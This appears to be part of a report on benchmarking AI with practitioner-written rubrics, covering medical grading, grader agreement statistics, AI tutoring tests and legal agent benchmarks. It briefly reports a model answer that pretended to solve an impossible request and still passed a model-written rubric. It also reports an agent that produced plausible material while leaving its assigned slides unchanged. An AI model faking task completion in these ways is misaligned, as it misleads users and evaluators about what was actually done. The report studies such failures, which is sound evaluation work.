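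Later research suggests that model-written rubrics still have gaps. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which graders were 27% more accurate on average with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. Extra computing power did not eliminate the difference. *RubricBench* (2026) includes an impossible request. The human-written rubric required the answer to say that the request was impossible, but the model-written one checked for particular software libraries, and an answer that pretended to solve the problem passed.

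*RubricRAG* (2026) found that models write better rubrics when they can see human-written ones for similar questions, though the results are still worse than rubrics written by people. *Rubricon* (2026) improved model-written rubrics by testing drafts on sample answers, but describes the results as "far from perfect". The people who wrote rubrics in this research were not always practitioners, so it mostly shows the value of careful human work.

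*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) comes closer to counting the failures that practitioners' criteria catch. The researchers entered HealthBench questions into Google and collected 3,474 AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against the physicians' rubrics. One general criterion required answers to contain no factual errors, and 93.4% of the overviews it applied to met it.

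For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific wrong or harmful claim to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for these questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim, including 28% of those that had passed the general check.

Only the criterion changed here, while the answers and the grader stayed the same. A general criterion relies on the grader's own medical knowledge, whereas a specific one supplies knowledge the grader may lack. This is good evidence that physicians' criteria expose failures that would otherwise go unscored. The size of the effect probably depends on the grader, though, since a stronger model than GPT-4.1 would recognise more errors unaided.

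The same study helps explain why models score so highly on HealthBench Consensus, which uses general criteria shared by many conversations. On accuracy and completeness, the overviews met 91% of these shared criteria but only 43% of those physicians wrote for a particular question.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest way to compare two markers is percentage agreement, the share of criteria on which they give the same mark. This can mislead when most answers pass. Suppose two nurses each mark 90 of 100 criteria as met. Even if each nurse chose those 90 at random, they would agree on 82 criteria on average, with 81 marked as met by both and 1 marked as not met by both.

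Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. If the nurses agree on 86 criteria, kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. *Does the Citation Matter?* reports a real example from a check of its automated coding of web pages, in which human and computer agreed 86% of the time on one measure but kappa was only 0.26.

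Vals AI has published enough detail about Public Benefits Bench, its test of food assistance advice, to work through a full example. Policy experts and the chosen grader, Claude Opus 4.7, marked the same criteria:

| | Experts: met | Experts: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Grader: not met | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Total | 82 | 40 | 122 |

Vals AI gives the total as 124, but these counts add up to 122, as do the counts for the three other candidate graders. The published agreement of 80.6% is 100 out of 124. Out of 122, it would be 82.0%.

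The experts passed 67.2% of the criteria and the grader passed 60.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.672 × 0.607 + 0.328 × 0.393, or about 0.54, which gives a kappa of 0.61. The four candidate graders agreed with the experts on 98, 98, 99 and 100 criteria, so the winner was not meaningfully better than the others. All four were stricter than the experts.

Grader errors affect comparisons between models as well as each model's score. This grader failed 18.3% of the criteria that experts passed (15 of 82) and passed 17.5% of the criteria that experts failed (7 of 40). Suppose experts would pass one model on 60% of criteria and another on 90%. With these error rates, the grader would pass them on about 56% and 75%, narrowing the gap from 30 points to 19.

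A standard correction reverses the calculation to estimate the true pass rate. It subtracts the false-pass rate from the reported rate, then divides by one minus the sum of the two error rates. *Does the Citation Matter?* applied the same correction to a different automated check. Here it raises the top score on Public Benefits Bench in October 2026 from 76.9% to about 93%. That figure is only an illustration, because the comparison used 20 replies, apparently all from one model, and the margin of error exceeds ten points. But it shows that a low score on a rubric can be due in good part to the grader.

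### How often practitioners and graders agree

A grader that agrees with experts 80% of the time is weak only if the experts agree with one another more often than that.

An overlapping team tested this in an earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024). Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 made the same comparisons. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians' overall preference 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so GPT-4 was much closer to chance than the practitioners were.

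Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25. Lay users agreed with the ordinary version 80% of the time. The written explanations suggest that GPT-4 and practitioners disagreed partly because GPT-4 tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while practitioners often wanted something shorter. One psychologist worried that too much information would alarm a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder. GPT-4 also overlooked some statements that practitioners considered harmful.

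Newer LLM graders do not necessarily share lay people's tastes. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed much more with experts than with crowd workers on the coherence, consistency and relevance of text summaries. On fluency, they agreed with the experts less than would be expected by chance. Judging a summary takes less specialist knowledge than judging a diet, so this result only partly counters the 2024 study's finding.

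OpenAI's check of the HealthBench grader was much larger. It used 60,896 marks from 186 physicians, who judged whether replies met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed these marks in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Two physicians usually marked each item, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the items. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. That puts kappa a little under 0.4.

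OpenAI reported the grader's performance as a macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" so that the more common mark doesn't dominate. A grader that marked every criterion as met would agree with the physicians 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* obtained 0.707 when it repeated the check. Scores between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agreed with a physician about as well as another physician did on these criteria.

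But the check covered only 34 general criteria, so it is little evidence of how well a grader applies the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. These catch the most specific failures. They may be easier to mark because they specify what to look for, or harder because they require finer medical distinctions.

Studies in other fields report similar levels of agreement. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of open-ended legal tasks, an automated grader agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59. In *Autorubric* (2026), two model graders agreed with each other on 78.5% of criteria for research reports, with a kappa of 0.53. Their kappa was 0.65 for the weakest of the three systems they marked and 0.40 for the strongest. If that pattern holds generally, automated marking is least reliable for the leading models, which buyers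 most want to compare.

Agreement between graders is also poor evidence that they are right, because they can share the same misunderstanding. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric's wording made model graders agree more with one another but not with people. A benchmark therefore still needs practitioners to mark a sample. Where their time is limited, the evidence favours spending most of it on writing specific criteria.

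### What it means when practitioners disagree

The nurse in the earlier example wanted a reply about ibuprofen to warn that the drug can harm the kidneys of a dehydrated child. If the reply says, "Keep him drinking, as ibuprofen can be hard on the kidneys," one nurse might mark the criterion as met and another as failed.

The two nurses' marks alone don't show why they disagree. The second nurse may have made an error by reading the reply too quickly. She may believe that a worried parent needs the danger spelled out, while her colleague prefers not to frighten people, which is a legitimate difference in practice. Or the criterion may be badly written because it doesn't say whether a hint is enough.

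To help separate random disagreement from different views of good care, the builders could ask each nurse to mark the same reply again a few weeks later, without showing her the earlier mark. If her mark changes, at least some of the disagreement is random. The builders could then rewrite the criterion to define exactly what counts. Any disagreement that remains after both steps, and that the nurses can explain, probably reflects different views.

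The HealthBench data suggest that missing information explains some of the disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas used labels that physicians had assigned to the conversations in a separate exercise. Physicians disagreed on 13.2% of items when there was no uncertainty, 13.4% when the medical question had no settled answer, and 28.0% when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. Doctors who accept that the evidence is unsettled can still agree on whether a reply handles it well, but agreement is much harder when nobody knows the patient's age or medication.

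Better-written cases would therefore remove some disagreement, though these labels explain only about 3% of the variation. Unusually strict or lenient physicians also explain little of it, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, and how much of that was random is unknown because no physician marked the same item twice. The random share may be large, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined slides of borderline breast tissue agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

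Different views of good care are easier to see in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 language model replies on eight aspects of safety and quality, using a shared rubric with five-point scales. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that they cite as the usual minimum.

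Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could be fatal, and highest on attention-deficit disorder. The psychiatrists also differed consistently, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another prioritized keeping the person engaged, and the third paid particular attention to culture. A reply that urges someone to call a crisis line immediately could seem responsible to the first psychiatrist and dismissive to the second.

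Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such divisions are, and broad scales leave more room for interpretation than yes-or-no criteria. The physicians who rated specific actions for NOHARM agreed far more closely. Asking practitioners about concrete actions, such as whether a reply should include a question about access to weapons, instead of how safe the reply is overall, may resolve some of the disagreement.

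Averaging ratings reduces random errors, because they tend to cancel out, but it hides principled disagreements. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 1 and another gives it 5, the average of 3 suggests a mediocre reply, though neither psychiatrist thought it was mediocre. When raters disagree on principle, a benchmark should publish their separate ratings.

Agreement among practitioners also matters when counting the failures that developers' tests miss. A benchmark has missed a failure if it passed a reply that nine out of ten nurses would reject. If only five would reject it, nurses disagree about whether the reply is acceptable, and a developer who adopts one group's criteria is siding with that group.

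## Testing a whole conversation: AI tutors judged as teachers

Unlike a doctor asking a chatbot for advice, a pupil may be helped more by a hint than by a complete and correct answer, because the aim is for the pupil to solve the next problem alone. A test of AI tutors therefore has to assess how much thinking a reply leaves to the pupil, and it may take several messages to tell whether the tutor left the right amount.

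### How a correct answer can be bad teaching

Suppose a ten-year-old has to say whether 2/3 or 3/4 is larger. She picks 3/4 and explains that 3 and 4 are bigger numbers than 2 and 3. Her AI tutor congratulates her and shows that 2/3 is 8/12 and 3/4 is 9/12. It then offers 3/4 and 5/6 as a second example, converts them to 9/12 and 10/12, and points out that 5/6 is larger. She replies that this makes sense.

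Every statement the tutor made is true, so it would get full marks under a marking scheme based on accuracy, but a mathematics teacher would reject the exchange. The girl's rule is wrong and led her to the right answer by luck. The tutor praised the answer, ignored her reason, and chose a second pair of fractions for which the rule also works. It also did all the conversions itself and never asked her for anything harder. A teacher might have asked her to compare 2/3 with 3/5, which has bigger numbers but is the smaller fraction.

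AI tutors that are good at solving problems don't always teach well. *MathTutorBench* (2025), an automated test of tutoring in school mathematics, found a trade-off between subject expertise and teaching ability. It also found that AI tutors did worse in longer conversations.

Later tests penalize some kinds of help directly. *TutorBench* (Siegel, 2025) describes a test from the AI data company Scale with about 1,500 conversations on school science and mathematics. Subject-matter experts, whom Siegel does not describe as teachers, wrote the opening questions and 15,220 marking criteria. Critical criteria are worth five points and the rest are worth one. A reply can lose five points for giving away the answer when the student wanted only a hint.

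A rubric might give five points for finding the student's mistake, five for a useful hint and one for an encouraging tone, and deduct five for stating the answer. A reply that did all four would score 6 out of 11. Without the deduction, it would score 11.

GPT-5, the best-scoring model when the test was released in September 2025, scored 55.65%. The builders had kept only conversations on which at least three of five leading models scored below 50%, so the figure is a poor guide to how often tutors fail in ordinary use.

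### When to help and when to hold back

A tutor is sometimes right to give away an answer, while at other times even a hint is too much help. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues argue that most tutoring tests reward one type of behavior whether or not it suits the moment. Their alternative, TutorMoments, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners.

The test starts from transcripts of online sessions in which volunteers and college students tutored American children in grades 2 to 7, almost always in mathematics. The researchers recruited 27 experienced mathematics teachers, who marked key moments in 122 transcripts where the tutor had made, or should have made, one of two moves. Scaffolding makes a problem more accessible, for instance by breaking it into steps. Pushing for rigor means asking the student to do harder thinking, such as explaining why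 an answer is right. Three or four teachers typically described each moment in their own words, covering what the situation called for, what the tutor did and how well it worked.

To test a model, the researchers stop a transcript at one of these moments and let the model take over as tutor. Another model plays the student, and the conversation runs for five more messages, three of them from the tutor. An automated scorer checks whether the tutor made the move that most of the teachers called for. It also checks for over-scaffolding, which means doing more of the thinking for the student than the student needed. A tutor that over-scaffolds gets a failing score for that moment even if it also made the right move.

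Seven models each took over at 520 moments, half of which called for scaffolding and half for rigor. They did so once with a plain instruction to tutor well and once with a prompt that explained the trade-off. The table shows three of them:

| Tutor | Scaffolded when appropriate | Pushed for rigor when appropriate | Avoided over-scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors in the transcripts | 45.8% | 18.2% | 49.6% |
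| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain prompt | 72.7% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, trade-off explained | 89.6% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 61.5% | 20.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, trade-off explained | 85.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.5, plain prompt | 26.9% | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5, trade-off explained | 77.3% | 53.1% | 66.5% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 helped too much at five moments out of six. All seven models improved when the prompt explained the trade-off, so they can hold back but mostly don't unless told to. That matters for students who just ask an ordinary chatbot for help. The longer prompt also roughly described what the test rewards, so the higher scores partly measure how well the models follow a teaching policy someone else worked out.

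Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary of the project, explains that the teachers were looking for moments where the tutoring could have gone better. This biases the sample against the human tutors, just as selecting hard cases for a medical test biases it against the models that failed those cases. The human scores therefore don't show that AI tutors are better than people.

The scorer is least accurate on rigor. In a check against the teachers' descriptions, it found 55% of the pushes the teachers had noted, and 76% of the pushes it reported were ones the teachers had noted too. It would therefore count about 27% fewer pushes than the teachers did, an error too small to explain a fourfold rise for Claude Opus 4.8. But Claude Opus 4.8 was also the scorer, so it may have scored its own tutoring too favorably.

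The scores also don't show how narrow the models' methods were. When the prompt explained the trade-off, most models pushed students mainly by asking them to justify their answers, which they did 2.8 to 5.1 times as often as the human tutors. According to Ai2, the human tutors used more varied strategies and were much more likely to step back and let the student work alone.

### What happens over several turns

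*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) reports that "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% of cases with a single student message to 77.8% in conversations of several turns. These figures cover only one of the test's eleven categories of harm, which includes students trusting the tutor too much, depending on it or becoming emotionally attached to it.

Averaged over all eleven categories, harm rose by about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. Harm from false or misleading information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%. The paper's tables also show that in mathematics, harm to students' ability to question and justify claims fell from about 68% to 26% across the ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The paper nonetheless calls false or misleading information the only exception to the rise.

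Even the rise in the relationship category may not be an effect of conversation length, because the single messages and the longer conversations also differ in their questions and in how the student applies pressure. Language models wrote the two sets of questions separately. Each single message combines a science or mathematics problem with a request that invites bad teaching, such as a demand for a shortcut. The longer conversations use a red-teaming technique in which the student starts with an ordinary problem and pushes a little harder with every message.

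A longer conversation also gives the tutor more chances to fail. The published percentages are consistent with one verdict per conversation. If one harmful reply makes the whole conversation count as harmful, and each reply independently has a 17.7% chance of being harmful, the rate for conversations with *n* replies is 1 − 0.823ⁿ. The conversations had five to eight turns, so the expected rate is 62% to 79%. The tutor's replies may therefore have been no worse at the end of a conversation than at the beginning.

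A cleaner test would make the same request at the start of one conversation and after several ordinary messages in another. The earlier messages could help or hurt performance, since models in Vals AI's test of benefits advice did better when they could ask follow-up questions. Hazra and colleagues also mostly tested older open-weight models, along with GPT-5-mini, so their rates don't describe today's leading tutors.

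*Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares knowing how to teach with doing it. Its benchmark, EduAgentBench, has 150 tasks. In 50 of them, the model gets all the evidence it needs and makes a professional judgment, such as diagnosing a misconception. In another 40, it tutors a simulated student over several turns, and in the remaining 60 it runs part of a course in a simulated online learning system. Across 11 models, the pass rates were 89.6% for judgment, 35.7% for tutoring and 32.7% for course work.

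In one course task, an instructor wants to help economics students who did badly on supply and demand. The model has to find the weak points in 120 old midterm papers, revise an assigned set of slides, write a quiz to match and notify the class. GPT-5.5 completed all four steps. GLM-5.1 wrote material that looked useful, but it left the assigned slides unchanged and its quiz was generic. Someone who read only the new material might have thought GLM-5.1 had done well.

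The three pass rates come from different tasks with different pass marks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder tutoring is. Models averaged 0.64 on the tutoring tasks, where the pass mark was 0.70, so many of the failures may have been near misses. The gap is still consistent with *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which gave models the same classroom scenarios in two formats and found that they were better at choosing a suitable strategy from four options than at writing a suitable reply. Medical exams that ask models to choose an answer have the same weakness as a test of the advice those models would write.

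### What teachers added

Teachers had little direct part in several of these findings. Hazra and colleagues took their list of 48 risks from research on learning, which has described students exploiting hints in tutoring software since at least 2004. Undergraduates, doctoral students with teaching experience and crowd workers checked the test cases. Chen and colleagues, who work at a Hong Kong university and at Alibaba's Qwen team, derived their tasks from theories of teaching. Developers can therefore learn from education research to test whether a tutor gives away answers, makes students dependent or helps too much, without asking a classroom teacher.

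Some of that research records what teachers do. *TutorCaseBench* draws on 300 published case studies, including some from special education, that describe individual students and what practitioners saw work with them. Language models turned these into 923 short dialogues, each ending with a student who, for example, refuses to work, gets upset or loses focus. Twelve university students, none of them described as teachers, checked a sample of the dialogues against the original case studies.

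A reply passes if it meets at least one criterion based on an approach that worked for the student in the case study. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 67.0% of the time when asked what to do next, but only 43.3% when asked to plan support over several weeks. A failed reply may still be good, because an undocumented approach might also work. Still, the test covers situations that, according to the paper, earlier tutoring benchmarks mostly left out because they assumed cooperative students. The test draws on practitioners' knowledge from the literature, but no practitioner helped build it.

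The teachers' contribution is easier to see in TutorMoments. In one transcript, a student began a new problem and said they didn't need help, but the tutor asked guiding questions through every step. A teacher called this over-scaffolding and added that the tutor had lost the chance to find out what the student understood. Because the tutor hadn't given away the answer, a rule against giving answers would probably have missed the problem, and a rule that rewards guiding questions would have given the tutor credit.

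Theory explains why too much help is harmful, but not how much is too much for a particular child. The teachers decided that, although the researchers had chosen the two categories and asked them to look for examples. They often disagreed. When several teachers judged the same moment, they all agreed on whether scaffolding was appropriate in 68% of cases and on whether rigor was appropriate in 63%. Nobody has had researchers or developers label the same moments, so we don't know how many failures only the teachers would have found.

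Teachers can also improve the tutor. Zhang and colleagues cite a randomized trial in high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues (2025). An ordinary GPT-4 chatbot improved students' practice but made them do worse afterwards without it, and instructions designed by teachers reduced that harm. This is the best evidence here that teachers' input affects learning. But the trial compared a chatbot using those instructions with an ordinary one, so it doesn't show that teachers write better instructions than a developer who has read the same research.

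There is little evidence from evaluations led by teachers or their organisations, and researchers or companies led every test in this section. The largest study of lesson planning, described in the next part, had 51 expert tutors compare AI-written plans using the researchers' questions, so the tutors judged the plans but didn't design the test. The main source on feedback on student work is TutorBench, which involved subject-matter experts. The closest evidence on support for disabled pupils is the planning half of TutorCaseBench, which doesn't test the formal support plans that schools write.

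### Whether higher scores mean more learning

None of this research shows that students learn more from tutors with higher benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues say they have not yet examined this for TutorMoments, and *MathTutorBench* was not meant to replace studies of learning.

The most direct evidence comes from *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 2,383 students on questions written to match those in the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. Each student took a 27-question test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a second test with new questions. Students with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, a difference small enough to meet the study's standard for equivalence.

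The researchers also ranked the AI tutors on teaching quality. The 51 expert tutors judged the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems, and an automatic check counted teaching behaviors such as asking for an explanation. Anthropic's models did well on all three rankings, but some models that did badly on them still produced gains equivalent to those from human tutoring.

The experts' judgments may still be useful despite that result. Each AI tutor taught only about 170 sessions, and individual gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. The difference between two tutors therefore has a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points, more than half the benefit of having an AI tutor at all. In such data, a teaching score that predicts learning moderately well could easily look useless. The experts' rankings did predict how often students disputed answers to practice problems, with fewer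 disputed from the tutors that experts preferred.

The study measured learning straight after the session, in adults who had signed up for paid research. It also had no group that practised alone, so some of the gain may come from doing problems rather than from the tutoring.

Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs a learning website, has tested changes to its AI tutor on live users. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues (2026) judge success mainly by whether students get the next question right without help. One change to the tutor's instructions cut how often it gave away the answer by 85.5%, and a switch from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 cut it by 96.7%. They report no significant change in how often students got the next question right in either case.

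Performance on the next question did improve, by 2.74% with a margin of error of 2.46, when the tutor had information on which earlier skills a student was weak in, suggested reviewing them, and showed a worked example. A worked example gives a lot of help, so a strict rubric might penalize it. Effects this small are hard to detect in experiments of one or two weeks, so having the tutor give away fewer answers may still have helped a little. Some of that reduction also disappeared later, as students found new ways to get answers from the tutor.

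Observing what students do with a tutor's feedback may be more informative than judging the text of the feedback. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (Niousha, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a GPT-4 tutor in a Berkeley programming course, using 10,235 code submissions. The newer version used an instructor-written list of common misconceptions.

The two versions of the tutor scored similarly on a standard teaching rubric. The older one identified the student's mistake 94% of the time and the newer one 98%. But on the first assignment, students acted on 67% of the older tutor's sentences and 83% of the newer one's. Students' helpfulness ratings were also more closely linked to how much they used the feedback than to the rubric scores. The versions ran in different years with different students, and neither use nor ratings measure learning.

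Speed may matter too, and none of the rubrics in this section reward it. In Northcutt and colleagues' mathematics sessions, faster replies went with more messages from students, more messages with more correct practice, and more correct practice with larger gains. These are only correlations, and they did not hold for the verbal test. At Khan Academy, students and teachers complained in interviews that the tutor was slow. In TutorMoments, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were among the top scorers but averaged more than ten seconds per reply, which is long enough for a nine-year-old to lose interest.

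## Testing a whole piece of work: legal tasks

A client relies on the whole of a law firm's memo on a deal, and one missing page can make the rest useless. Most legal benchmarks have instead asked short questions about single clauses or brief sets of facts. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 88% on the best known of these, LegalBench, but completes only 27% of the assignments in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). Lawyers helped write both tests, so authorship alone can't explain the gap.

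### LegalBench's short questions

In *LegalBench* (2023), Guha, Nyarko and colleagues assembled 162 tasks from 36 collections of legal data. They publicly asked legal professionals for tasks that tested an interesting skill or had a practical use. Some contributors practised law, but most of the paper's 40 authors worked at universities, so the benchmark is more the work of legal academics than of practitioners as this report defines them.

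In one task, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model has to determine whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs the contract. The prompt includes the rule that the code covers movable goods, so the answer is the code. In another task, the model has to determine whether a clause lets one company audit the other's books. All but seven of the 162 tasks have a fixed set of answers, and 112 have only two options, so random guessing would get about half of those right.

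The paper reports that its tasks contain no long documents because most models could read only a few pages when the project began. One source was a set of annotated contracts meant to test whether software could find clauses in a long text, and the team reduced it to classifying one clause at a time. Every question has an objectively correct answer and tests a single step, such as spotting the issue or applying the rule. In a law exam, a student has to take all the steps in order, and an early mistake spoils the later ones.

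Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) leaderboard in October with 88.6%, and the twentieth-place model scored 85.7%. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87.0%, so a year of rapid progress has added less than two points. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers notifying someone of a lawsuit. Models that cite Rule 5, which covers serving later papers, get no credit. Vals AI calls the question tricky because both rules deal with notice.

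### A client matter instead of a question

LAB gives an AI agent an instruction of about fifty words, a folder of documents and tools for reading and writing files. One task concerns the fictional purchase of Crestview Software Solutions for $458 million. The folder holds eight important contracts and other files that may not matter. The agent must find every clause that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues. One criterion checks whether the memo includes the fact that an exclusive licence would stop being exclusive after the sale, and another checks whether it totals the financial exposure.

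According to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, practising lawyers split real client matters into the tasks a partner would delegate and wrote the rubrics. But the agent doesn't see the original files. Grupen and colleagues say a "document and scenario generation pipeline" helped Harvey produce tasks in large numbers. The lawyers' contribution is therefore clearest in what the rubrics require.

Harvey, which built LAB, sells legal AI and so has an interest in what buyers believe about general-purpose models. LawSites, a legal technology news site, points out that Harvey's team chose what counts as good legal work, in consultation with research partners. Harvey also trains its own model on tasks with the same structure. None of this makes the test wrong, and it helps that other organisations can run it. Harvey has published most of the tasks and supplies a held-out set of 120 to Vals AI and to Artificial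 Analysis, another benchmarking firm.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in May that the best model completed 7.1% of held-out tasks. By 19 November, the best score on Vals AI's version was 27.1%. Between the two results, Harvey corrected some tasks and Vals AI improved the software that runs the agents, so better models account for only part of the rise. With 120 tasks, a score of 27% has a margin of error of about eight points, which makes the top five models on that leaderboard hard to tell apart.

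### The arithmetic of all-criteria scoring

LAB's headline score is the all-criteria pass rate, so a model with a 94% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria would complete only 0.94⁶⁰ of its tasks, or 2.4%, if its errors were independent. The leading models do several times better than this calculation predicts from their own criterion pass rates, as Vals AI's November results show:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks completed if errors were independent | Tasks completed |
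|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 10.4% | 27.1% |
| Muse Ember | 95.6% | 6.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 3.6% | 16.3% |

The third column assumes 60 criteria per task, the average for the first public release. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a Stanford student paper, counts 74,990 criteria across the release's 1,251 tasks. Harvey describes the held-out tasks as similar in kind, but the leaderboards don't give the number of criteria in them, and the comparison is sensitive to that number. If each task had 35 criteria and errors were independent, Gemini 4 Argon would complete 27% of tasks, the same rate Vals AI observed. A mixture of short and long rubrics would also raise the completion rate predicted from independent errors. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, a model that passes 94% of criteria would complete 8% of tasks instead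 of 2.4%, because it would do much better on the short ones.

The public tasks provide a better check because anyone can count their criteria. *Parthenon Law* (2026), which tested a framework for legal agents on all 1,251 tasks, reports a median of 57 criteria per task. Its agents met up to 90.2% of criteria and completed up to 12.0% of tasks. If errors occurred independently at that rate, the agents would complete only about 0.3% of tasks. Differences in rubric length could hardly explain a fortyfold gap, so the errors are almost certainly concentrated in some of the tasks.

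Errors can cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model meets 99% of the criteria on half its tasks and 89% on the rest. Its average is still 94%, but it completes 27% of its tasks, nearly all from the easier half.

One oversight can also cause an agent to fail several criteria at once. The Crestview rubric has between four and nine criteria for each legal issue, covering the facts, the severity, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent that never opens the right contract will probably fail all of them. If the agent always met either all or none of the criteria for an issue, and had a 94% chance of meeting them for each of the nine issues, it would complete 0.94⁹ of such tasks, or 57%.

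If errors are scattered, a law firm has to make a small repair to almost every document. If they are clustered, some documents are sound and others have a large gap, which is better for the firm only if someone can tell them apart without redoing the work.

The scoring rule also magnifies mistakes by the automated graders. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a document meets, and those errors are independent, a perfect lawyer would pass only 0.98⁶⁰ of the tasks, or 30%, about the same as Gemini 4 Argon. The grader in Vals AI's test of benefits advice wrongly failed 18% of criteria. LAB's graders must be far more accurate than that, or no model could score 27%. Faulty criteria also lower scores. Harvey removed 17 that no agent could meet, and if each was in a different task, 14% of the held-out set had been impossible to complete.

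### Format, scoring and authorship

Much of the difference between the headline scores on LAB and LegalBench comes from how they are scored. If LAB's rule were applied to LegalBench, with questions grouped into sets of 60 and every answer in a set required to be right, a model that gets 88.3% of questions right would pass fewer than one set in a thousand, assuming its errors are independent. Gemini 4 Argon has a higher criterion pass rate on LAB (96.3%) than accuracy on LegalBench (88.3%). The two percentages measure different things, but they make it hard to argue that LAB's completion rates are low mainly because lawyers ask for something models can't do.

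LAB is nevertheless better at separating strong models. Among the eleven models on both of Vals AI's leaderboards, scores span 24 points on LAB and six on LegalBench. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.80, so LegalBench predicts a good deal of the LAB ranking, but with some large misses. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores higher than Grok 4.7 on LegalBench (87.0% to 84.4%) but completes fewer LAB tasks (12.1% to 18.3%).

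Lawyers matter more for deciding what the criteria should cover than for the folder format or the strict scoring. A developer could copy both of those, but would need legal knowledge to recognise that a particular licence clause might change the price of a deal. No study has had developers write rubrics for the same matters, so the number of issues they would miss is unknown.

### Whether a partner would mark this way

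Harvey argues for all-or-nothing marking because a report that finds eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful. A report on Crestview might meet the other 56 criteria and still leave the buyer paying $458 million for an exclusive licence that stops being exclusive on the day of the sale. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test in which agents search US law for themselves, independently adopted the same rule.

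Another argument for the rule is that a partner who knows a memo is 95% right, but not which 5% is wrong, may have to check all of it. The time saved then depends on how often memos need no correction, which the criterion pass rate doesn't measure.

But a partner who finds one mistake in a memo marks it up and sends it back, whereas LAB scores a single attempt with no feedback. The criteria cover severity ratings and formatting as well as legal substance. Suppose one agent overlooks the exclusive licence, and another gets everything right except that it rates a risk "high" where the rubric specifies "critical". Both score zero, as would an agent that submitted a blank page. A partner could fix the second memo in a minute, and might not agree that it needed fixing.

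Neel Guha, LegalBench's lead author, now objects to pass-or-fail marking more generally. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) argues that the quality of legal work is a matter of degree, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which of two answers is better. It applies this criticism to both LegalBench and LAB. In its new benchmark, several attorneys compare pairs of responses, and their preferences determine the ranking. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected both rubric scores and such comparisons from attorneys on the same work. It suggests that attorneys may recognise persuasive force or strategic judgment but struggle to write criteria for them in advance.

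Even Harvey gives some partial credit when it trains its own model, basing part of the reward on the fraction of criteria the model meets. With all-or-nothing marking alone, a model that almost never completes a task would get almost no signal about which attempts were better.

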